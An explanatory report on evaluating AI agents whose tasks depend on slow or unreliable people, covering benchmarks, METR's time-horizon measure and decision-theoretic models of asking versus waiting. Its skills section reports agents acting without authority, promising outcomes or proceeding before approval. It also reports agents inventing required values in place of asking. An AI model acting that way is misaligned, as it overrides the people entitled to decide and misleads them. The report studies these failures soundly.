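# Evaluating AI agents on tasks that depend on slow or unreliable people

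## What it means for an agent's task to depend on other people

An AI agent is a system, usually a language model with access to software tools, that takes many steps towards a goal without a person dictating each one. People now use agents to make purchases, book travel, do programming work and handle customer complaints. Many of these tasks are human-dependent, meaning the agent cannot complete them correctly without information, a decision or an action from a person. That person may take a week to answer, answer only half the question, or be wrong. An evaluation that gives the agent everything it needs at the start cannot show how the agent behaves in those conditions.

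A purchase illustrates most of the ways a task can depend on other people. Suppose a manager tells an agent to buy a packing machine for a warehouse but forgets to mention the latest acceptable delivery date. A finance officer must approve the payment, and a supplier's sales representative must send a quote because the machine has no list price. The manager is the user, the person who gave the agent the task and for whom it acts. All three people are collaborators, people whose contributions the task needs. The example of the missing date comes from *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026), a mathematical study of agents that share one busy manager.

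Nothing in this purchase is technically hard. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) separates technical difficulty, which remains even when the agent has the goal, the inputs and the authority to act, from organisational difficulty, which comes from having to get those things from other people or activities. A task can have a lot of one and little of the other. Their example is a human resources employee who must work out staff service dates after a merger. The calculation may be trivial, but the information may be spread across the handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees, and it may conflict. The number of people involved is a poor guide to organisational difficulty, because twenty people working separately may need little coordination, while one missing approval stops the purchase.

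### What people contribute

People can supply information that the agent cannot get elsewhere. The supplier's price is a clear example. The delivery date is less clear, because records of earlier orders might contain it. In Wang and colleagues' model, the agent can search such records, but searching takes time away from the rest of the job, and the agent does not know whether the answer is there. After a failed search, the next one is never more likely to succeed, and is usually less likely. An agent therefore often learns that it needs a person only after searching and finding nothing.

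The manager may also have preferences that aren't recorded anywhere, such as not wanting a refurbished machine or favouring the brand that the maintenance crew already knows how to repair. The manager may not think of these until a shortlist arrives. Even when the agent has all the facts it needs to work out an answer, an unstated preference can leave it with several workable options and no way to tell which one the manager would accept.

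An agent may also need permission, which the person who knows most about the task may be unable to give. The maintenance chief may know best which packing machine to buy but have no right to order it. Even after persuading the chief, the agent still needs the finance officer, who may know nothing about packing machines, to release the money.

Finally, some tasks require actions that only a person can take, such as measuring the loading door, signing the contract, or logging in to the bank with a personal credential. The agent may have every fact and permission and still be unable to proceed.

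Who holds the knowledge and authority needed for a task affects the result even when the task stays the same. In *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, Hsu and Lu (2026) tested four models on two versions of eighteen customer-service tasks, with the same criterion for success. In one version, the agent worked through a single intermediary who held all the tools. In the other, the tools were split among six role-holders, and the agent had to discover who could do what. All four models succeeded less often with six role-holders, though the drop was distinguishable from statistical noise for only two. Language models played the role-holders and never referred the agent to the right colleague. People in a real office often would, so the size of the drop may not carry over. An agent there would still have to find out who holds what, obtain it, and get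 the holder to act.

### Clarification, feedback and control

*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides human input into three forms. Clarification supplies missing, ambiguous or conflicting information, as when the manager tells the agent that the machine must arrive by 1 March. Feedback is a judgement of something the agent has already produced, as when the manager reads a shortlist of three machines and objects that the cheapest has no service contract. Control determines whether an action goes ahead, in what form, and who carries it out. The finance officer exercises control by approving the payment, refusing it, or making it personally. The agent can request any of these forms of input, and people can also offer them unasked.

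The same message can be control or feedback, depending on the stage of the task. "Don't use that supplier" is control if the agent is about to send the order, and feedback if the supplier is only on a draft list. An agent that asks the manager which budget to charge is requesting clarification, while one that asks the manager to log in to the supplier's website is requesting control, because the manager takes over part of the action.

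The distinction matters most when an agent needs permission to act. A manager who answers "by 1 March" has clarified the task but hasn't approved anything. The agent can get information through clarification or, later and after more work, through feedback on a draft that got it wrong. It can get permission to pay only through control, however much detail the manager provides.

### How people fall short

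The simplest problem is that people can be slow to reply. A response delay is the time between an agent's request and a person's reply. For ordinary email, *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (2015) reports a median reply time between pairs of users of 47 minutes and a mean of 1,157 minutes, or just over 19 hours. The mean is so much higher because a minority of replies come extremely late, though most come quickly. These figures also leave out messages that never received a reply. After a day without an answer, an agent cannot tell whether the reply is late or will never come.

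Intermittent availability looks similar to the agent but has a different cause. Availability is the probability that a person can answer in a given period. A finance officer may need two minutes for each approval but handle them only on Tuesdays and Fridays. Wang and colleagues model this as a fixed chance that the person is free in each period. If the chance is one in four, the person will first be free in the fourth period on average. Real absences cluster more than this, at weekends and over holidays, so an agent with access to a calendar can do better than one that has only the person's average availability.

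An unreliable collaborator is a person who may not reply, or whose reply may be incomplete, wrong, inconsistent or later changed. Total silence at least has a standard remedy, which is to follow up. In *Flowr* (2026), a design for agents that run supermarket supply chains, one agent logs every exchange with suppliers and follows up within set time windows when a supplier has not replied or has confirmed only part of an order.

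Incomplete replies are normal between people and don't imply carelessness. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, review decades of research on conversation and find that speakers often start with a minimal description and rely on the listener to ask for more. Sending a rough message and clarifying it later often takes less effort than composing a perfect one. Clarifying takes longer in text, because a misunderstanding can last for several messages before anyone notices it. Agents do not always ask for the missing details. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025), simulated users who sent very short, unfinished messages led agents to make up values that a software tool required. In the purchase, the agent would be entering a delivery date on the order form that nobody had given.

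Even a complete reply can be wrong, conflict with another person's, or become outdated. The supplier may misread the stock list and promise two weeks when the order will take six. The manager may say March while the warehouse lead says April. Or the manager may change their mind on Thursday and decide that the warehouse needs two machines. That is no reason to distrust what the manager said on Monday, but the agent still has to update the order and perhaps ask finance again, since an approval for one machine does not cover two.

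An agent's information about who knows what can also be wrong. *LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* (Jhamtani, Andreas and Van Durme, 2025) describes simulated organisations in which the staff directory was sometimes imprecise. In 22% of the questions, the agent had to follow a referral from someone who lacked the information to a colleague who had it. In 9%, the organisation did not have the information needed for an answer, and the right response was to say so.

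### Why a late answer and a wrong answer need different handling

An agent can plan around a delay because almost any task includes some independent work, meaning work the agent can do while a question is still unanswered. In the purchase, this includes comparing machines and calculating shipping costs. Suppose the independent work takes two days and the manager takes a day and a half to reply. If the agent asks about the delivery date at the start, it has everything it needs after two days, the longer of the two times. If it asks only after finishing the independent work, it needs three and a half days, the sum of the two.

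None of this helps if the manager misremembers the date, because by asking early the agent just gets the wrong answer sooner. Wang and colleagues assume that every answer is correct in order to separate timing from reliability, so their results cover only the harm from waiting.

An agent that doubts an answer can check it, but checking also takes time or effort and is worthwhile only if the result could change what the agent does next. If the supplier promises delivery in three weeks and the manager can wait three months, an error of two weeks changes nothing, but if the manager can wait only 22 days, the agent should call the supplier again. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested whether seven language models could judge when to check. They used 324 scenarios with imperfect partners whose behaviour followed known rules, so that they could calculate the best choice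 exactly. Six of the seven models repeatedly paid for tests that were not worth the price. Of 108 such tests, 61 could not have saved anything even if they had been free. The seventh model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made the best choice at every stage in 314 of the scenarios, so at least one current model can make this judgement well when someone has written down the odds and the costs, which nobody has done in an office.

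Slowness and unreliability also interact. Checking one person's answer with another person adds a second delay, so an agent should confirm less often with slow people than it would with a fast database, and start any necessary checks earlier. Asking a slow but accurate manager the same question three times takes up the manager's attention without improving the result.

### How tests grade an agent

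A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring them, used to compare systems. In an agent benchmark, each task usually comes with an environment, such as a copy of a shop's order database and the tools to change it. When the agent stops, a program compares the final state of the database with the correct one, or a second language model reads the record of the run and grades it against written criteria. The main score is usually the share of tasks the agent passes.

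Checking only the final state can miss failures in tasks that depend on other people. An agent that ordered the right machine at the right price without waiting for finance would leave the same order in the database as one that waited. As Barres and colleagues point out, an agent that produces a correct output may still have bypassed an approval, disclosed something improperly, or finished too late for others to adjust.

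Agents also need to succeed consistently, because a manager placing a real order cannot run the agent three times and pick the best result. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) places agents in simulated workdays with colleagues played by language models. The best of the eleven models tested, OpenAI's Astra 6.2, passed 68.2% of tasks on a single run, but only 50.0% on all three runs.

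When a task depends on other people, failure is harder to attribute than success. In the experiment by Hsu and Lu, when an agent approached the right participant but still did not get a fact, it was impossible to tell from the records whether the agent had asked badly or the simulated participant had answered badly.

### The skills at stake

The purchase requires seven skills. *CoworkerBench* provides some of the evidence that agents lack them. Barres and colleagues had a language model read each failed run and identify what the agent did wrong.

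- Noticing that input is needed. Nothing in the manager's request flags the missing date, and an agent that overlooks it or invents one has gone wrong before any collaborator is involved.
- Choosing whom to ask. The warehouse lead may know the date, but only finance can approve the payment. In 274 failed checks the agent relied on summaries, logs or assumptions when a particular person held the real answer.
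- Asking well and early. One message with the two questions that matter costs the manager less than five messages over a day.
- Using the wait for independent work.
- Following up. The most common failure of timing, with 573 failed checks, was to wait passively until a known deadline had passed.
- Checking the reply for gaps and errors, where a different answer would change the order.
- Not acting without authority. In 243 failed checks the agent promised a date, an outcome or a colleague's time before the person who owned that decision had agreed. In another 154 it asked the right person and then went ahead within minutes, without waiting for the reply.

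Following up and respecting authority can conflict when finance is late to approve a payment and the supplier's quote expires at five o'clock. The agent still cannot pay without approval, but it can remind the finance officer, look for someone else with the right to approve, or ask the supplier to hold the price.

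## Why most agent evaluations leave other people out

An agent can score well on the time horizon, the most widely cited measure of AI agents, without ever waiting for a finance officer or following up with a supplier. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the time horizon in 2025. It measures an agent's ability in human working time. Forecasters extend the upward trend in time horizons to predict when agents will handle projects that take people months or years. Most projects of that length depend on other people, but METR built its tasks so that one person or agent could finish them alone.

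### How METR estimates a time horizon

An agent's 50% time horizon is the human working time of the tasks it completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) estimates it from 170 software and research tasks. These include picking out a shell script from four file names, which takes a person three seconds, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, which takes eight hours. Skilled professionals made timed attempts at most of the tasks. The length of each of those tasks is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives less weight to one very slow attempt.

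The researchers then ran each model about eight times on each task. A program scored every run, and the researchers converted the scores to success or failure before fitting a curve to each model's results:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function *σ* turns any number into a probability. When a task is as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel, so the chance of success is *σ*(0), or 50%. The models' 80% horizons, the task lengths at which they succeed 80% of the time, were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. If the ratio is five, a model with a two-hour 50% horizon completes 24-minute tasks 80% of the time and four-hour tasks a little over a third of the time.

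OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in that study, and the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The trend is more robust than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

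Data on task length is weakest for the longest tasks. METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that experts estimated the lengths of 29% of them because METR had no valid measurement. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes that such estimates are more common among the long tasks. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

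A 12-hour horizon means that an agent can replace 12 hours of human labour with a 50% success rate. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the 2025 paper, explained this in a January 2026 note for METR, adding that agents usually finish much faster than people. The calculation ignores how long the agent takes. The tasks don't involve waiting for anyone, but if they did, an agent that waited three days for an answer would score the same as one that got it at once.

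### What METR's tasks leave out

Each task consists of written instructions, a place to submit a solution and a program that scores it. The professionals and the models use the same set-up. In one 56-minute task, the agent has to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and has to infer the conversion rules from example files. In an office, the quickest way to learn those rules would often be to ask whoever designed the format.

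Kwa writes in the note that the tasks are self-contained, whereas most of the months-long work people do requires collaboration, and that "we have no tasks involving multi-turn interaction with a human". The 2025 paper had already listed features of real work that its suite mostly lacks, including dealing with other agents, changing environments and high reliability requirements.

Kwa and colleagues tried to check whether such features matter. They scored the tasks longer than a minute against 16 "messiness" factors, features that often make real work harder than a benchmark task. These include real-time coordination, limited resources, a novel situation, an environment that changes while the agent works, and scoring that isn't purely automatic. A task's messiness is the number of factors present. Among tasks of similar length, models did worse on the messier ones. But their performance improved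 at a similar rate on the more and less messy halves of the suite, and the researchers found no sign of a plateau on the messier half.

That is mildly reassuring for anyone who wants to extend the trend to real work, but it provides very little evidence about tasks that depend on people. The score combines coordination with fifteen other factors, so a low success rate on messy tasks could come from any of them. None of the tasks involves a conversation with a human, so any task that earned the coordination point must have earned it some other way, such as by requiring the agent to keep up with another program. The researchers also read a sample of failed runs and noticed that agents still struggled when they had to seek out relevant information themselves, which is the same skill an agent needs to notice a missing delivery date.

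Another of their checks comes closer to measuring the value of a colleague. They compared how long real issues from METR's own code took the people who maintain it and outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, and the models did about as well as you would expect from the contractors' times. Much of the difference presumably comes from knowledge that the maintainers already had and the contractors had to work out. The check doesn't show whether an agent that could put two questions to a maintainer would save hours, or would ask the wrong questions and save nothing.

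Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, pointed out in 2025 that most emails take much less than an hour to write, yet models with one-hour horizons had not automated them. An agent answering a message about a job has to know whether the recipient wants the job, and an agent following up on a project has to know what two people said in a meeting. Access to a calendar or a transcript would provide some of this information. The agent has to ask for the rest, and METR's measure does not reflect how well it asks.

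### METR's update of November 2026

METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and others that are more open-ended, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

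Models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Still, METR rated the newest models, Opus 5.5 and its peers, "borderline above the bar" on this work, while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

Both tasks address a weakness of the older suite, which rewarded only what a program could check. As Newsroom America describes them, neither is a human-dependent task. METR's staff grade the finished evaluation design, but the agent doesn't have to consult them while working on it. A METR researcher designing an evaluation would normally show someone a rough version first and find out that it measures the wrong thing. Newsroom America's account doesn't suggest that any task in the new suite includes this kind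 of exchange, so there is no good reason yet to think that the gap Kwa described in January has closed.

### Tests that grade finished work

Evaluations based on real jobs rather than software puzzles can also leave other people out of the task. GDPval, which OpenAI published in 2025, takes tasks from 44 occupations and has experienced professionals compare the model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. The model gets a written request with any reference files and returns a finished product, but it cannot send the client a question or a first draft.

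The Remote Labor Index, released by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI in October 2025, tests agents on 240 freelance projects, using the original briefs and files. Human graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. The best agent at release met that standard on 2.5% of projects, but that figure is now more than a year old. A more lasting limit is that the index excludes work that requires talking to a client or being part of a team. Freelancers do talk to their clients, so the finished work that graders use for comparison may reflect conversations the agent never had.

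An agent evaluation can leave out colleagues even when it tests business workflows, where they would seem to belong. AutomationBench tests agents on workflows that run across several applications. *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the format that AutomationBench shares with two other suites: a written instruction, a working software environment, and a program that checks whether the agent did the job. A task writer could build a simulated colleague into the environment, but the format doesn't require one.

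| Evaluation | Source of the tasks | Who judges the result | Whom the agent can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's suite before November 2026 | Mostly software and research tasks | A program | Nobody |
| GDPval | Requests from 44 occupations | Professionals in the field | Nobody |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | Human graders | Nobody |

Two of these evaluations use people to judge finished work, so automatic grading alone is a weaker explanation for why people are absent everywhere else.

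### Why designers leave people out

The best reason to leave other people out is the cost of their time. METR's 2025 study used 2,529 hours of human attempts, and Kwa calls both writing the tasks and timing people on them "super expensive". But METR pays for those attempts once and can reuse them for every new model, whereas a live collaborator has to be there for every run. If each run of the 104 tasks in the two harder parts of that suite needed ten minutes of a person's attention, eight runs per task would take about 139 hours per model. METR had estimated horizons for 33 models by its January 2026 revision. Testing all of them this way would have taken about 4,600 hours, nearly twice the time spent on all the human attempts. Realistic delays would also add days to runs that now take minutes or hours.

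Designers also want tests they can repeat. A person who has explained the delivery date seven times will explain it differently the eighth time, and may start volunteering it before being asked. Scripted replies solve this problem, but a scripted colleague never misunderstands a question in a new way. Averaging over more runs and more people also solves it, but brings back the problem of cost.

The need for automatic grading is a weaker reason to leave other people out than it seems. Although a program can't easily judge whether a message to a supplier was tactful, it can use log timestamps to check whether the agent paid before the finance officer's approval arrived or sent a reminder before a quote expired. Designers could grade much of an agent's behaviour towards other people this way.

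The preference for automatic checks also affects training, because developers train agents on the same kind of task. According to Luo and colleagues, companies that produce training tasks accept or reject each one based on whether it runs, whether its checking program rejects wrong answers, and whether the model solves it sometimes but not always. Kwa observes that anything a program can grade can become training material, so scores on such tasks tend to overestimate performance in the real world. If agents train mostly on tasks that involve nobody else, their skill at working with colleagues could lag behind their technical skill, and tests of the same kind would not reveal the gap. This is a guess about training, but it's a good reason to measure the two skills separately.

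The last reason is fairness between models. If one model gets a patient finance officer and another gets an irritable one, their scores aren't comparable. Random assignment deals with that over enough runs, as it does in medical trials. Giving every model a complete brief is also an odd way to be fair, because some models are better than others at noticing that a brief is incomplete, and a buyer would want to know which ones are.

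Leaving people out is still sensible for measuring technical ability. Hsu and Lu's experiment with divided tools showed how hard it is to tell who caused a failure once a second party is involved, and a self-contained task avoids that problem. But readers go wrong when they use the score to predict how an agent will perform on work that involves other people.

### From a week alone to months with other people

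The argument that many readers take from the chart has these steps:

1. Leading agents complete half of the self-contained software tasks that take a person about a week.
2. That length will keep doubling every few months.
3. A project that takes a person months is no harder for an agent than a self-contained task of the same length.
4. So agents will soon complete half of the projects that take people months.

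METR's measurements loosely support the starting point, and the doubling has continued for years. At 3.6 months per doubling, a 40-hour horizon would reach METR's definition of a month, 167 working hours, in a little over seven months. The assumption that a project is no harder than a self-contained task of equal length has no comparable support. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that the agent can replace an employee who gets the usual feedback from a manager for three years, or that it can do the job with no manager at all. Kwa writes that this question has no right answer without tasks that involve a human.

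Suppose an agent has the technical skill to complete a project half the time, but the project also requires 20 exchanges with other people, and mishandling any one of them ruins it. If the agent handles each exchange correctly 95% of the time, it gets through all 20 only 36% of the time, so it completes the project about 18% of the time. At 99% per exchange, it completes the project about 41% of the time. Its time horizon would be the same in both cases, because its technical skill is the same. Real projects are more forgiving, since people notice mistakes and repair them.

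Data from inside AI companies suggest that real work is harder for agents than benchmark tasks, but they don't show that colleagues are the cause. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated that the best models in September 2026 should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own internal work, which implies a horizon there of about 12 minutes. The exact ratio is unreliable because Naam extrapolated the 26.7 hours from a different index of AI ability. Even if the gap is real, vague goals and missing context could explain it as well as slow colleagues could, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone.

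Other figures from OpenAI are more flattering. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that its agents finished, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described agents that carry out well-defined research tasks of up to a few days "under human direction", while people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. This is good evidence that agents can do long stretches of work inside a human organisation, but it doesn't show how they would fare if the people directing them were late or wrong.

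Leaving other people out of evaluations could understate what agents can do, for two reasons. First, human workers have slow colleagues too, and METR's human times leave out waiting just as its agent runs do. If a finance officer takes a week to approve a payment, a human employee loses the same week as an agent, and may forget to follow up. An agent's failure on a task that depends on other people therefore doesn't show that a person would have done better. Second, self-contained tests deny agents help that they would get at work, where a stuck agent can ask the maintainer instead of failing as it would on METR's tasks.

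The reply is right that the direction of the error is unknown, but it works less well for speed. Suppose a job takes an employee five days of work and involves six days of unavoidable waiting. An agent that does the work in half a day is ten times as fast as the employee on a self-contained test, but it finishes the real job in 6.5 days against 11, which is less than twice as fast. For success, each has an advantage. An employee usually knows who is on holiday and can walk over to the finance office, while an agent never forgets a scheduled reminder. Finding out which advantage matters more would require a human baseline that METR's 2025 study didn't collect, with employees and agents doing the same job and depending on the same slow people.

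## Theory: when an agent should ask, wait or carry on

A test that includes slow people needs a standard for how the agent should have dealt with them. An agent that finishes late may have asked too late, or its manager may have been away all week. Decision theory, which compares choices by their expected benefits and drawbacks, offers a way to tell these cases apart. Since the 1990s, researchers have applied it to software that interrupts people, and recent models cover agents that keep working while they wait for an answer.

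### Asking as a choice with a cost

LookOut, a 1990s program from Microsoft Research, read a user's email and could open the calendar to schedule a meeting. For each message, it estimated the probability that the user wanted this, then did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) proposed choosing the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

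Suppose the right outcome is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and interrupting the user subtracts 0.2. If the user wants a meeting with probability *p*, going ahead is worth *p* and doing nothing is worth 1 − *p*. Asking is worth 0.8 whatever *p* is, because the answer leads to the right outcome. The program should therefore do nothing when *p* is below 20%, ask when it is between 20% and 80%, and go ahead when it is above 80%. If interrupting subtracts 0.4 because the user is concentrating on something else, asking is best only when *p* is between 40% and 60%.

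Agents built on language models can make the same comparison. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a question as the expected utility of acting after the answer minus the expected utility of acting now. The agent subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's value, then asks the question with the highest result if that result is positive. As with checking a reply, a question has no value by this measure if no answer could change what the agent does.

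Sometimes the agent can act first and let the user correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that estimates the value of asking and of acting by simulating the user's replies. On a household planning benchmark, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, against 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. In a separate question-answering test where simulated users could easily correct a wrong answer, the agent often estimated that asking first had no benefit. By the same reasoning, an agent should send the manager a draft shortlist rather than ask about every preference, but it shouldn't send the supplier an order based on a guess, because cancelling an order is usually expensive.

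### When the answer may come late

LookOut could drop a question the user ignored, because the user could always open the calendar by hand. Dropping a question is harder when other people are waiting for the result. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe this problem in their own research group, where software assistants rescheduled members' meetings. Each assistant had to decide whether its user would arrive on time. An early version sometimes asked the user and then waited indefinitely, while the other attendees sat in the meeting room.

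The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided for itself. One assistant reached the limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. The researchers concluded that an assistant should plan a sequence of steps in advance. For example, it could ask the user, postpone the meeting once to allow more time, and decide alone only if there is still no reply.

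In their model, the value of leaving a decision with someone is

$$EU = \int_0^\infty P(t)\,\big[EQ(t) - W(t)\big]\,dt$$

where *P(t)* is the probability density of a reply at time *t*, *EQ(t)* is the expected quality of the person's decision, and *W(t)* is the cost of having waited that long. The agent should take the decision back once the expected cost of further waiting exceeds the advantage of the person's judgement over its own.

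A fixed time limit on waiting for a reply is often a mistake. If every minute of waiting does the same harm and the chance of a reply in the next minute never changes, the expected further wait is as long after an hour of silence as it was at the start. An agent that was right to ask should then keep waiting. A limit makes sense if each minute does more harm than the last, or if a longer silence makes a reply less likely, as it usually does with email, where most replies come quickly.

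The rule also assumes that the agent is allowed to decide, so it could apply to the delivery date but not to the finance officer's approval.

### Several agents and one manager

Wang, Liu and Wang's 2026 model adds independent work and competition for one person's attention. A manager has several agents, each handling one purchase with one requirement missing, such as the latest acceptable delivery date. In each period, an agent can search past records once, do one unit of independent work, or wait.

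Sending a question takes none of the agent's time. In each period, the manager is free with probability *a* and, when free, answers at most one question. While waiting for an answer, the agent can keep working or searching, and it withdraws the question if a search finds the answer. The purchase is complete when the agent has finished the independent work and knows the requirement. A central controller makes all these choices for every agent.

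Whether to search depends on how likely the next search is to succeed. Let *p* be the probability that the records contain the requirement, and *α* the probability that one search finds it if they do. After *k* failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

$$q(k) = \frac{p\alpha(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p(1-\alpha)^k}$$

The denominator is the probability that the first *k* searches all fail, either because the records don't contain the requirement or because the agent missed it each time. The numerator is the probability that the agent misses it *k* times and then finds it. If *p* is 0.6 and *α* is 0.5, the first search succeeds with probability 0.30. The probability that the next search succeeds falls to 0.15/0.70, or 0.21, after one failure and to 0.075/0.55, or 0.14, after two.

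The controller tries to minimise the expected total cost:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \big(w_i C_i + c_i S_i + \kappa_i Q_i + \eta A_i\big)\Big]$$

The four terms, added up over all purchases *i*, are:

- Delay: *C* is the number of periods until purchase *i* is complete, and *w* is the cost of each period, which is higher for urgent purchases.
- Searching: *S* is the number of searches, and *c* is the cost of each one.
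- Interruptions: *Q* is the number of questions sent, and *κ* is the cost of notifying the manager.
- Answers: *A* is the number of answers the manager gives, and *η* is the cost of the time each one takes.

A withdrawn question still interrupts the manager, but the manager doesn't have to answer it. The best policy depends on how someone weighs the manager's time against delay, and that weighting can't be derived from the model.

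### Separating avoidable from unavoidable waiting

Suppose the packing machine purchase involves four periods of independent work, the manager is free with probability 0.25 in each period, and there are no records to search. If the agent asks at the start, it works while it waits. The purchase takes longer than four periods only if the manager is busy in all four, which has probability 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. In that case, the agent waits four more periods on average, so the expected total is 4 + 0.32 × 4, or about 5.3 periods. If the agent asks only after finishing its work, the expected total is 4 + 4, or 8 periods.

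The eight periods therefore consist of 4 periods of work, 1.3 periods of waiting that no agent could have avoided, and 2.7 periods of waiting caused by asking late. The same calculation works for an agent that asks partway through:

| Units of work done before asking | Mean periods to finish | Unavoidable waiting | Avoidable waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 5.7 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
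| 2 | 6.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 1.3 | 2.7 |

A test could use this split to score agents fairly when people are slow, by counting only avoidable waiting, which is the delay the agent could have prevented. A score based on total time would penalise the agent for the manager's absence, and a score that ignored time would miss the delay caused by asking late.

A score from a single run would depend partly on when the manager happened to be free. If the manager is first free in the ninth period, an agent that asks at the start and one that asks after four units of work both finish in nine periods, so asking late looks harmless. If the manager is free in periods two and nine, the early agent finishes in four periods and the late one in nine. A tester should average over many possible schedules, or score each decision by the delay it would cause on average. Delay should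 be measured from when a competent agent could have noticed the gap, which may be after the work has begun.

### When to search and when to ask

An agent that has finished its independent work can only search or wait for the manager. Wang and colleagues prove that its best policy depends on two thresholds for the number of failed searches, one for sending the question and one for giving up the search while the question is pending. With a question pending and the manager busy, another search is worthwhile if

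$$q(k)\left(\eta + \frac{w}{a}\right) > c$$

A successful search avoids the manager's cost of answering, *η*, and an expected delay to the purchase of 1/*a* periods, each costing *w*. Suppose *η* and *w* are both 1, a search costs 0.1, the manager is free half the time (*a* = 0.5), and *p* and *α* are still 0.6 and 0.5. A successful search is then worth 1 + 1/0.5 = 3, and the agent should keep searching until it has failed five times.

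When the agent should ask depends on the penalty for interrupting the person. In this example, it should ask immediately if the penalty is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. If it has already sent the question, it should stop searching after five failures, because searching can no longer avoid the penalty.

Having independent work to do can make it better for an agent to ask sooner, even though it is in less of a hurry for the answer. The agent can do that work while it waits for the manager to reply, but not while it searches for the answer itself.

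Wang and colleagues give an example in which delay, interruptions and answers each cost 1, a search costs 0.1, the manager is free half the time, and a single search has a 50% chance of settling the matter. With no work left, searching first costs 3.1 on average and asking first costs 3.3. With one unit of work left, searching first costs 3.60 and asking first costs 3.55. Asking first is then better by only 0.05, but it raises the probability that the manager has to answer from 50% to 75%.

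The effect is common in larger versions of the problem. When agents could search repeatedly, one more unit of work raised the expected number of answers under the best policy in at least 88% of the settings studied. Letting agents withdraw questions lowered the total cost in all of these settings and also increased the number of answers in 19–40% of them. A test that penalises every question would therefore sometimes mark an agent down for making the best choice. Counting questions is useful only if the test also accounts for the delay those questions prevented.

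### When several questions compete

Wang and colleagues prove that no priority score based on a question's urgency and the chance of finding its answer elsewhere is always optimal. Giving each question such a score would be the simplest way to manage competing questions, but the best one to answer first can depend on what else is waiting.

The counterexample has three tasks, such as buying a packing machine, a forklift and a label printer. The manager can answer one question per period. The packing machine has an urgency of 4 and a 75% chance that a search will answer its question. The forklift has an urgency of 1 and a 10% chance. The label printer has an urgency of 0.5, and only the manager can answer its question.

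With only the packing machine and forklift questions waiting, the manager should answer the packing machine question first, for an expected cost of 6.10, compared with 6.14 for starting with the forklift. Once the label printer question is added, it is better to start with the forklift, for an expected cost of 7.36 compared with 7.65. The packing machine's agent can probably find its own answer, which leaves the manager free to answer the printer question in the next period.

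Such reversals are rare. In 3,942 random sets of three tasks, adding the third task changed which of the other two should come first in 2.0% of sets and changed the best policy's first choice in 0.8%. A simple priority score could therefore work well most of the time, even though it cannot always be optimal.

Finding the exact best plan is impractical for large numbers of tasks, because the number of possible situations grows exponentially. The researchers' Pairwise Coordination Policy approximates it with problems small enough to solve exactly:

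1. Calculate the lowest expected cost of each task as if it had the manager to itself.
2. Calculate the lowest expected cost of each pair of tasks sharing the manager. The extra cost compared with handling them separately is the pair's price of shared attention.
3. Estimate the future cost of any situation by adding the individual costs and the pairwise prices.
4. In each period, choose the combination of searches, work and questions with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost.

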